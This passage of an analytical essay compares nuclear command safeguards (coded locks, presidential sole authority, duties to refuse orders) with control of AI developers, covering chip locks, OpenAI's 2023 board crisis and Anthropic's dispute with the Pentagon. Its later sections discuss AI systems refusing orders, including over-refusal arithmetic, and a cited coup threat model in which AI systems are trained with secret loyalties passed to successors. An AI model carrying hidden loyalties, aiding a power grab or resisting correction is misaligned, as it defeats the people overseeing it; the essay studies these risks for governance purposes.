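Petrie presents a design and does not report building a chip. Designing and manufacturing one would take years, and replacing the chips already in use would take longer. The companies that design AI chips would also have to cooperate, and in August 2025 Nvidia publicly argued against kill switches in its products. Data centers kept offline for security would have to let a small amount of data out. Faulty blocks could also shut down legitimate users. Petrie had earlier proposed a version using security hardware already in chips, which would be quicker to introduce but less secure.

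The design also falls short of the start switch because its licences allow a chip to work but do not specify which job it may do. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or workloads, and approval by several parties, to future work. He also leaves open who should decide whether to grant a licence.

### Copies do not carry the lock with them

A thief who steals a warhead takes its lock too, and cannot copy the warhead. But a thief can copy model weights and run them on any suitable chips without locks, instead of the developer's locked chips. Chip locks would limit this only once most of the older chips were out of use.

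Chip locks would protect better against the secret training of a new model than against the use of a stolen one, because training takes far more chips than running a finished model. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Suppose a group has slightly fewer than 10,000 chips, none with working locks. A training run that would take 100,000 chips three months would take this group about two and a half years. But if one copy of a stolen model fits on 16 chips, the group could run about 600 copies at once.

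The closest equivalent to a PAL for model weights is encryption with a key that someone else holds. A thief who copied only the encrypted file could not use it. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a usable copy exists wherever the developer runs it. If that copy leaks, nobody can lock it again.

### A lock that has to open every day

A PAL may never have to be unlocked for actual use, but an AI developer's chips run around the clock, so their locks would need constant approval. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day. Software would have to issue them, and people could decide only the general terms.

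Constant use helps with "always", because users will notice the same day if a lock wrongly refuses to open, while a fault in a PAL might stay hidden until a war. But constant use also makes every delay expensive. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a day's stoppage costs $4.8 million. The developer would have a strong reason to ask for licences that last for months or cover any job, which would do little more than a code of zeros. If Blair is right, Strategic Air Command gave up the benefit of its locks even though they caused it no daily losses.

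### Who holds the other key

The locks on weapons in Europe could restrain allied crews because the United States held the codes and did not fully share its allies' interests. The Minuteman locks apparently restrained nobody before 1977, because one command controlled the missiles, the locks and the code. A developer that issues its own licences would be in the same position. Its locks might stop a thief or a rogue engineer, but a chief executive who wanted a reckless training run could order the licence.

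To guard against that, someone outside the developer must hold a key and be free to refuse. A regulator could do this for a private company, but would be much less useful for a state project, because the same head of government could instruct both. Foreign governments would be more independent, but a more independent key holder is also more likely to have interests of its own. If the run would increase the developer's lead, foreign governments would have a reason to block it even if it was safe.

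The lock should also cover as little as possible. Sastry and colleagues would apply theirs to the riskiest uses of finished models as well as to training. Under that design, if the developer needed a large number of chips to defend against an attack, a key holder that was offline or undecided could stop the developer from acting. Limiting the lock to large training runs would avoid most of this problem, since a developer with a long lead can usually delay a run without serious harm.

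It also matters when locks are required. Kennedy could insist on them because he could withhold the weapons until the plans were ready. Governments and chip suppliers have similar leverage before they deliver chips to a developer, but lose most of it once the developer has enough chips without locks or can make its own. By the time a developer is dominant, it may be too late to make it accept a lock that someone else controls.

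## Sole authority and the person at the top

Screening, paired crews and coded locks all restrain people below the president. The president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The order is valid without anyone else's consent, and nobody has the job of checking whether it is wise.

Presidents also don't go through the reliability screening that officers who work near nuclear weapons must pass. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) mentions John F. Kennedy's strong pain medication, Richard Nixon's heavy drinking before he resigned, and Ronald Reagan's Alzheimer's diagnosis five years after he left office. A missile officer who drank as Nixon reportedly did would probably have lost his certification.

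### How the president came to hold the decision

Sole authority began as a way to stop the military from using the bomb. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, traces the policy to the days after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It was published on a website run by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons.

President Harry Truman gave no written approval for the attack on Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved the order. A 1943 agreement also required Britain's consent, so the first nuclear attacks formally needed more outside approval than one ordered by an American president would need today.

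On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, the head of the bomb project reported that another weapon could be ready to drop in about a week. The Army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to use it on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that day that he had stopped the atomic bombing. One member wrote in his diary that Truman disliked the idea of killing "all those kids".

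After the war, Truman kept control of nuclear weapons by limiting the military's access to them. A 1946 law put them in the custody of a civilian agency, and he never let the armed forces have more than nine complete bombs. But nobody had written down who could order their use. In May 1948 the Secretary of the Army asked who could, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might act on their own initiative. The National Security Council answered that September in a paper called NSC-30, which left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required".

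Truman's White House said in 1950 that, "by law", only the president could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, but no such law existed. Sole authority rests on directives and custom, and is usually justified by the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Department of Defense reaffirmed sole authority in 2024.

Truman's order of August 1945 made the president's consent necessary for using nuclear weapons, and NSC-30 made it sufficient. Fear of eager generals is a good reason to require the president's consent, but it doesn't explain why no one else's consent should be required.

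### How an order would go out

If sensors detected an incoming attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, lawyers and other officials. According to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), he would then choose from prepared options in the "football", a satchel carried by an aide, and prove his identity with codes on the "biscuit", a laminated card. The order would then go through a Pentagon command center to US Strategic Command.

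The president can also start this process when nobody has attacked. Kos and Gibbons think the conference is required in practice, though not by law. The nuclear policy analyst Joe Cirincione, in *Why Was Nagasaki the Last City Bombed?*, thinks a president could skip it and missiles would launch less than five minutes after the call. CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) rejects the idea that presidents can use the weapons in any way they like.

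Accounts differ on how officials would behave, but the formal position is less disputed. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) sets it out. The defense secretary only gives advice, though many people believe he has to confirm a nuclear launch order, and a determined president can go around him. Officers are supposed to refuse illegal orders, but no one can veto a legal one.

### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

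In late 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had served in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course, and a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He appealed, and the Air Force maintained that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum later made the case widely known.

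Hering's question and discharge are well documented. He had not refused an order. The Air Force had a reasonable argument that a force in which every launch officer judges the president's sanity would fail the always requirement. Wellerstein accepts that junior officers should not make this judgment but asks who should, and the Air Force did not name anyone in its reply.

In the summer of 1974, as Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders not to act on emergency orders from the president until they had checked with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. The evidence for this is weak. It comes mainly from press reports and later recollections, and no written instruction is public. Kos and Gibbons point out that Schlesinger had no legal authority to enforce such an instruction, and that its effect in a crisis is unclear. A commander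 who received a genuine order from Nixon would have had to choose between obeying the president and following Schlesinger's instruction.

General Mark Milley's case is the best documented because he testified about it. In January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask about the safeguards against a nuclear launch by President Donald Trump. Milley told her that by law he was outside the chain of command, but directives put him in the "chain of communication" so that he could advise the president. He then went over the launch procedures with senior staff.

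Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* portrayed that meeting as an attempt to make sure no launch happened without him. Milley told the Senate that he had not tried to change the process or put himself in the chain of command. He had also called Chinese military officials in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure them the United States was not about to attack. He testified that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack and that the defense secretary had directed him to tell the Chinese so.

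Milley said he only reminded people of the existing rules, which gave him a chance to advise but no power to stop anything. The book describes him as closer to Schlesinger, turning a right to be consulted into something like a veto.

Wellerstein thinks the kind of improvised veto these episodes suggest may be the worst arrangement of all. It adds uncertainty during a crisis, when deterrence depends on clarity, and it can't be relied on to stop a bad order unless the order is obviously insane. It also puts military officers in a position to overrule an elected civilian, which Truman wanted to avoid. Some people find the episodes reassuring because they suggest that someone would step in, but Wellerstein asks why, if a veto is desirable, nobody makes it official.

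### What presidents have done with the authority

Kos and Gibbons studied the 14 presidents from Truman to Biden and found that the responsibility usually sobered them. Eisenhower said that a briefing on the war plans "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Nixon was visibly horrified to learn that the smallest attack in the plan would use 1,750 weapons. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended a surprise attack on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but Kennedy chose a blockade.

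This is roughly what Truman expected, with the civilian at the top holding back the military. One exception is Nixon, who later said he had considered using nuclear weapons four times. Kos and Gibbons conclude that no president has seriously contemplated striking first at another nuclear-armed state. This is doubtful, because Nixon's four cases included disputes over the border between China and the Soviet Union, which both had nuclear weapons.

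Fourteen presidents are also too few to show that the next one will be safe. If each had the same independent chance of ordering a reckless strike, that chance could be nearly one in five and still be consistent with none of the 14 having ordered one. This calculation leaves out what we know about individual presidents, but for some of them that knowledge is not reassuring.

Sole authority can also give the president less control than it appears to. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* argues that when one person decides, whoever supplies that person's information has enormous influence. For decades presidents asked for smaller nuclear options and the war planners largely failed to provide them, so a president who wanted a limited response might have found only massive ones in the satchel. Military staff told civilian officials at the Pentagon that they had "no need to know" the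 details of the plan.

### Three proposals for reform

About 61% of Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, according to a 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites. Some reform proposals would add another person, some would add an institution, and others would give the president more time.

**Certification by other officials.** The political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that two cabinet members should have to certify an order. The defense secretary would confirm that it was authentic, and the attorney general would confirm that it was within the president's authority and otherwise legal.

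The usual objection to involving more people is that it could slow the response to an imminent attack and make American threats less credible to enemies and allies, a concern recorded in a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). An adversary might also try to kill or isolate the certifying official. Wellerstein replies that the system could revert to sole authority under conditions set in advance, which would remove the adversary's incentive. A similar proposal by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would require consent from the next two people in the line of succession, unless they could not be reached in time.

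Certification of legality has a different weakness, since a reckless order may be legal. Wellerstein notes that the United States has long considered many kinds of nuclear attack compatible with the laws of war. The president also appoints the attorney general and can fire them the same day.

The value of a second official depends on that independence. Suppose again that 5% of valid orders are reckless, and that an independent official would refuse 80% of those and 2% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 orders, the official would block 400 reckless ones and 190 sound ones. Requiring the official's consent would be worthwhile unless blocking a sound order did more than about twice as much harm as carrying out a reckless one. A loyalist who refused only 10% of reckless orders would block 50 of them and the same 190 sound ones. Requiring the loyalist's consent would be worthwhile only if carrying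 out a reckless order did nearly four times as much harm as blocking a sound one.

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2017 that would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Members reintroduced it in 2023 and 2025. The president could still order retaliation alone, so much of the objection about delay does not apply.

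But the United States has long used the possibility of first use to protect allies from conventional attack, and an ally might doubt that Congress would ever vote for it. Wellerstein suspects that the bill's supporters don't expect Congress to either, which would make the bill a ban on first use in effect. He adds that just asking Congress for permission could set off an international crisis. Supporters can reply that a decision to start a nuclear war deserves a slow and public debate, and that a threat that depends on one person's impulse may not reassure allies much.

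A congressional veto could block a launch order, but Congress could not use it to order a launch itself. Some scholars object that members of Congress are often more warlike than the president, but that would only make the veto a weak check.

The bill would also leave large gaps. If a small state fired a single missile that failed in flight, the president could apparently still respond with as many weapons as he liked. And presidents may not obey Congress. During the American war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, called on Congress and senior officials to prevent nuclear use there. More than 200 civil society groups later asked Congress to make clear that it did not authorize nuclear use, although Trump had said by then that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore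 Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* reports that Congress had passed a few war powers resolutions, including one on Iran that year, but none had stopped a military action.

**A delayed response.** In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), Admiral James Winnefeld writes about a president who has bad information and only minutes to act. He once headed the command that watches for attacks on North America, and after observing many exercises he thinks a president would probably be uncertain whether an apparent attack was real.

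At present, a president warned of an attack must either launch at once or do nothing. Winnefeld would add a third option, ordering a response that begins a few hours later and uses submarines, bombers and any land-based missiles that survive. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry out the order if the attack was real and killed the president.

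Suppose the president thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack is real. An immediate launch then has a 50% chance of starting a war by mistake. The delayed order starts a war by mistake only if the attack isn't real and the president is unable to cancel the order. If the chance of being unable to cancel is one in 1,000, the overall risk falls to one in 2,000.

The deterrence objection is that an attack would destroy most of the land-based missiles before the delay ended. Winnefeld answers that the submarines would remain, that the adversary would know a response was coming even if the president died, and that the president could still launch immediately if he was sure. These replies are strong, but the proposal would not restrain a president who is reckless rather than rushed, because he alone would decide whether to delay or launch immediately.

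### States that require two people

Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase for authorizing a nuclear strike, and a launch is thought to require two of the three. Wellerstein says it is unclear whether one of them must be the president. If any two are enough, the system would still work after the president's death, but the minister and the general could also launch without him while he was alive. If his consent is required, he would need only one of the other two to confirm his order, and he appoints both.

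Israel may have a stricter rule that requires both the prime minister and the defence minister to agree. When the prime minister is also the defence minister, as has often been the case, another minister takes the second role.

China shows why that provision is necessary. Its system is believed to require approval from the heads of two committees, but the same person heads both. Wellerstein concludes that a system that relies on separate roles as a check should not let one person hold them all.

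These accounts are uncertain because none of the three governments publishes its procedures in detail, but they still weaken the claim that deterrence requires a single decision-maker. Russia and Israel both worry about surprise attack, arguably more than the United States does, yet both are thought to require a second person's consent to use nuclear weapons.

### Who can give a valid order at an AI company?

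At an AI developer, at least four parties could claim the last word on a training run, a release or a transfer of weights.

| Party | Basis of its authority | Who can remove it | Weakness as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Powers delegated by the board | The board | Usually makes the order that needs checking |
| Board | Company law and the company's charter | Whoever elects the directors | Relies on management for information |
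| Controlling shareholder | Votes to elect and remove directors | Usually nobody | May also be the chief executive |
| Government | Legislation, licences and emergency powers | Voters, where there are free elections | May want the system for itself |

In an ordinary company the board outranks the chief executive, but it may have little power over one who controls the shareholder vote. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and his special shares give him a majority of the votes, so he could replace directors who opposed him. As in China, one person holds several roles that on paper look like separate checks.

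### OpenAI in November 2023

Even a board with undisputed legal authority may be unable to use it. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

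Over the next four days the board named two interim chief executives in turn. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman came back as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The reasons for the dismissal are still disputed. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety.

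In November 2023 OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but its decision could last only if the staff kept working and Microsoft kept supporting the company. The employees may have been right to back him, but they were not neutral, because most of them held shares and were about to have a chance to sell some. Staff and investors could defeat a board's decision in the same way if it tried to stop a dangerous training run that they and the chief executive wanted.

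The crisis also nearly created the problem of multiple presidents, because in an emergency that weekend, staff might have received conflicting instructions from the board, an interim chief executive and Altman.

### OpenAI and Anthropic since then

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and can appoint and remove its directors. Most directors, including Altman, sit on both boards, so the foundation is a less independent check than its formal powers suggest. The foundation also has a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model, and Altman is not on it. This is close to a veto, which nobody has over a president's order to use nuclear weapons. But the committee's published power concerns releases, and a training run or internal use of a model can also be dangerous.

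Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees own no shares. This makes the trustees more independent of management than Altman's fellow directors are of him. However, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Both structures work mainly by determining who runs the company. This is a slow way to stop a single order, and neither company has tested its structure in a conflict as serious as OpenAI's in 2023.

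### What a faithful copy would do

A dominant developer that copied nuclear control in every detail would reliably carry out whatever its chief executive decided. A president at least faces elections, a term limit and possible impeachment, while a chief executive with a friendly board or a majority of shareholder votes faces none of these.

The arguments for sole authority are also weaker for an AI developer. Wellerstein lists four of them:

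- *Speed.* A president may have minutes to respond to missiles, while a developer with a long lead can usually wait for a second approval.
- *Deterrence.* An enemy might try to disable a nuclear force by killing an official whose consent it needs. A rival gains much less by delaying a release for a few days until a substitute takes over.
- *Decisiveness.* One person may decide more firmly than a group. But a second approver who can only say yes or no leaves the planning to the chief executive.
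- *Civilian control.* Elected leaders should control the military. At a private company, this argument supports a role for public authorities and gives no support to the chief executive.

Using a model against an adversary is the exception. If an attack is under way and the attacker's system must be disabled immediately, a missing approver could do as much harm as a missing president. The developer could let the decision revert to one person in that case, as Wellerstein suggests for nuclear weapons, but only for defensive actions it has listed beforehand. Otherwise a chief executive could avoid the check by declaring an emergency.

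For the other decisions, the developer should do what Truman did in August 1945 but not go as far as NSC-30. No team could start a large run or release a model without the chief executive's consent, but an independent approver would also have to agree. If the chief executive gave twenty orders a year, one of them reckless, an approver as good as the official in the earlier example would let through one reckless order every five years instead of one every year. The approver would also block a sound order every two or three years, which usually means a delay for a developer with a long lead.

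The chief executive must not be able to dismiss that approver, and the approval has to hold even if most of the staff object. A technical lock that needs the approver's key would help, since a threat to resign would not open it. In state projects, the head of government might be able to instruct the approver, so some proposals require a supermajority of several parties.

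## Refusing an authorized order

An order is valid here if the right person gave it in the right form, so a valid order can still be illegal or foolish. An independent approver can stop an order before it becomes valid, and the recipients of a valid order may refuse to carry it out. At an AI developer, some recipients will be AI systems. Whether a recipient should refuse depends on what is wrong with the order.

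| | Invalid order | Valid but unlawful order | Valid and lawful order thought unwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear force | A crew rejects a message with the wrong codes | A general won't destroy a city just to kill its inhabitants | A commander won't carry out a lawful strike that he expects to widen the war |
| AI developer | An engineer ignores a release order from a hijacked account | An engineer won't break into a rival's network for the chief executive | An engineer won't start an approved training run that she thinks is dangerous |
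| What the refuser must judge | Whether the order is genuine | The law and the facts | Whether the decision is a good one |
| Usual rule | Refuse | Refuse if the order is clearly unlawful | Object, then obey or resign |

Rejecting a forged order doesn't violate the always requirement, which covers only valid orders. Refusing an unwise order protects against recklessness, but it makes every recipient a judge of policy. The duty to refuse unlawful orders is a compromise between obeying every order and letting each recipient decide which orders to obey.

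### Why the rule on unlawful orders is hard for a launch crew to apply

American service members must obey lawful orders. Military courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys risks being wrong. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A person who carries out an unlawful order can use obedience as a defense only if they did not know the order was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. A military appeals court applied this test in 1973 when it upheld the conviction of Lieutenant William Calley for killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam.

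Soldiers at My Lai could see that the villagers were unarmed, but a missile crew has only the brief launch message to go on. Whether the strike is legal depends on the target, the military advantage, the expected civilian deaths and the alternatives. The message includes none of this, so the crew cannot tell from it whether they are being ordered to retaliate for an attack or to commit a massacre.

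Crews have to rely on other people to check that an order is legal. Military lawyers review the prepared plans in advance, which should remove the plainly illegal ones. But a strike that is lawful in response to a nuclear attack may be unlawful in response to a border skirmish, and the lawyers cannot know in what circumstances a president will order it.

This leaves most of the duty to refuse with the few senior officers who would speak to the president. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in November 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal, and that they would then work out a legal option. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led the command from 2011 to 2013, told a Senate committee the same month that he would not have proceeded with an order he considered illegal. Asked by a senator what would happen next, he said he did not know.

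### What Petrov and Arkhipov decided

People who hope that someone would refuse often cite two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov. Neither refused an authorized order to launch.

Petrov, the officer who reported a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983, had no power to launch, and nobody had told him to. His job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors, who might have given an order. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. If he had been wrong, his superiors would have lost several minutes of warning, so his decision to report a false alarm also put the always requirement at risk.

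Arkhipov was aboard the submarine B-59 near Cuba on 27 October 1962, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and had reason to wonder whether war had started. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and that Arkhipov helped talk him out of using it. Other veterans have questioned parts of Orlov's account, and the popular version, in which Arkhipov cast the deciding vote among three officers, has weaker support.

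Savitsky had no order from Moscow to fire, and by most accounts he needed one. Arkhipov therefore helped prevent an unauthorized launch by a frightened commander. He could do so partly because he was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be aboard. A junior officer with the same doubts might have had less effect.

Both men's cases show that one person's judgment can prevent a disaster if that person has some information and enough standing to be heard. They provide little evidence about what a crew would do with a genuine order from a national leader. Such evidence probably doesn't exist, because no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945.

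### What leaders lose when people stop cooperating

People who might refuse also influence which orders a leader gives. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs enough people to help and enough others not to interfere. If AI systems could do all of these people's work and were loyal to the leader, the leader would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

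Suppose that a plot needs 20 officials and that each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all 20 cooperate only about 1.2% of the time. Now suppose that 20 copies of one AI model fill those roles, with a 20% chance that the model's training makes it refuse. The copies all make the same choice, so the plot gets the help it needs 80% of the time. Real officials don't decide fully independently, since people in a coup tend to watch which side is winning, but they still vary much more than copies of one model.

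Davidson and colleagues describe two other ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Developers could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the public while working for one person. A few leaders could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into military equipment. These dangers can combine:

1. A chief executive replaces engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions.
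2. He tells them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
4. The armed forces buy systems descended from these and pass them as safe.
5. The systems help him seize power.

The first step matters most for a duty to refuse because it removes the engineers who might have objected to the second step. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped restore a chief executive by threatening to leave together. Staff could also use the same threat to stop a chief executive, unless AI systems are ready to take over their work.

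The argument depends on AI systems that surpass top human experts in the relevant fields. The first two dangers also depend on institutions having put such systems in important positions. Davidson and colleagues considered such systems far beyond the AI of April 2025. They think the risk is significantly higher if a single project leads the field, so their argument is especially relevant to a dominant developer.

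Their proposed remedies for developers include:

- rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, both in the documents that set out how a model should behave and in government contracts;
- audits of models, training data and code for secret loyalties;
- security strong enough to hold against the company's own senior executives;
- sharing capabilities, and information about them, with several independent parties.

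Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and nobody should direct enough military systems to stage a coup alone.

One objection is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could cancel these measures first. Davidson and colleagues accept that this could happen to many of the measures. They reply that some, such as government oversight, are outside one leader's control, and that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never try. The second reply is more convincing, because a leader who wants to cancel a measure still needs staff or systems that will help. The measures therefore have to be in place before the staff are gone.

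### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One of Forethought's recommended rules is that AI systems follow the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues develop this idea and argue that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when the person they work for tells them to. An agent that obeyed its user and ignored the law would be like a henchman, but harder to deter than a human one because it would not fear prison. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights.

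If it worked, law-following AI would restore some of the check that a human workforce provides. In the example of the 20 copies, a model whose training makes it refuse 99 times out of 100 would give the plot a 1% chance of getting help, about the same as with 20 human officials.

If an AI system refuses an order, a leader can reword the request a thousand times and delete the record of each attempt, whereas a human official who refuses remembers the request and may warn others. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of the thousand will almost certainly succeed. A refusal is therefore much more useful if it also goes into a record that the leader can't delete and that someone independent reads.

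Like a launch crew, an AI system would also have trouble getting the facts it needs to judge an order. An agent that receives a small part of a larger task may not know what the whole is for, and a leader can split up an illegal plan so that every part looks harmless. It is also unclear whose reading of the law the agent should follow. It will rarely refuse the leader if it accepts the opinions of the leader's own lawyers, but if it ignores them, the developer has built a system that interprets the law without anyone having appointed it to do so. Court rulings are a better guide, but they usually come long after the order.

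Wrong refusals could also outnumber right ones. Suppose a government's AI systems receive a million orders, of which 100 are unlawful. If they refuse 95% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones, they will block 95 unlawful orders and about 10,000 lawful ones. Users would soon demand a way around the refusals. If the systems refuse only clear cases, they might block 60 unlawful orders and 10 lawful ones. This is a good argument for copying the military's standard of patent illegality, even though the systems would still carry out 40 unlawful orders.

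A lawful order can still be reckless. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI engineer follows every legal instruction, including one to build secret loyalties into its successor, because no law forbids it. Forethought therefore recommends a separate rule that AI systems used for research refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. A developer could add rules against other kinds of recklessness it can foresee, but not against every kind.

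### Whether a model should refuse its own maker

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic states that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude may also act as a conscientious objector and decline other requests from Anthropic that it considers seriously wrong. But it should not deceive the company or resist a legitimate attempt to stop or retrain it.

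The distinction between refusing a task and resisting correction makes sense while nobody can reliably verify a model's values. A model that wrongly refuses a task causes a delay, which people can fix. If it also resists correction, they may be unable to fix any of its mistakes. After the incidents in which agents acted without orders, few developers would want a model to act on its own view of what its makers should have ordered.

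The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source and places certain rules above every message a model can receive, including OpenAI's own system messages. An OpenAI employee cannot override these rules just by typing an instruction to the model.

Neither document can bind the company that wrote it, because Anthropic and OpenAI can change their rules or train a model without them. They may also fail to make a model follow the rules. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company said that some specialized models did not fully fit it. A chief executive planning something reckless would presumably use a model without the restrictions, so the rules need the protection against senior executives that Forethought recommends.

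### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, fought publicly over who may refuse a lawful use of AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the dispute began.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with these limits in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

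That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

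Anthropic and a defense official gave conflicting accounts of one exchange from the negotiations. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said that Amodei's answer amounted to telling the Pentagon to call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defense.

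The accounts can't both be right, but the worry behind the question is reasonable either way. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a system that required the military to ask its supplier for permission during that time would fail the always requirement. If Anthropic's account is accurate, permission for missile defense already existed and nobody would have to call.

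On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to exclude a supplier. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth issued designations under two laws.

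The excluded uses would have been lawful by the Pentagon's own wording, so Anthropic was refusing something it considered unwise or unsafe. An AI system built only to follow the law would have had no reason to refuse. But Anthropic's refusal differed from an officer's, because an officer has a duty to obey lawful orders and a supplier like Anthropic ordinarily has no duty to accept a contract.

### Two courts, two designations

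Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given it a hearing first. She also found that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and relied on the claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought this claim was hard to reconcile with the government's conduct, because Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security and officials had kept negotiating with it afterwards. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

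On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the reason for it. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

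Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review shares some of her concern in its commentary, arguing that on the majority's reading, a software company could count as a risk because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

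The rulings are compatible on the definition of a supply-chain risk, since the two statutes use different words, but they are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin saw retaliation, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted only because Anthropic refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning, which rests largely on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing military business, and the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations collapsed.

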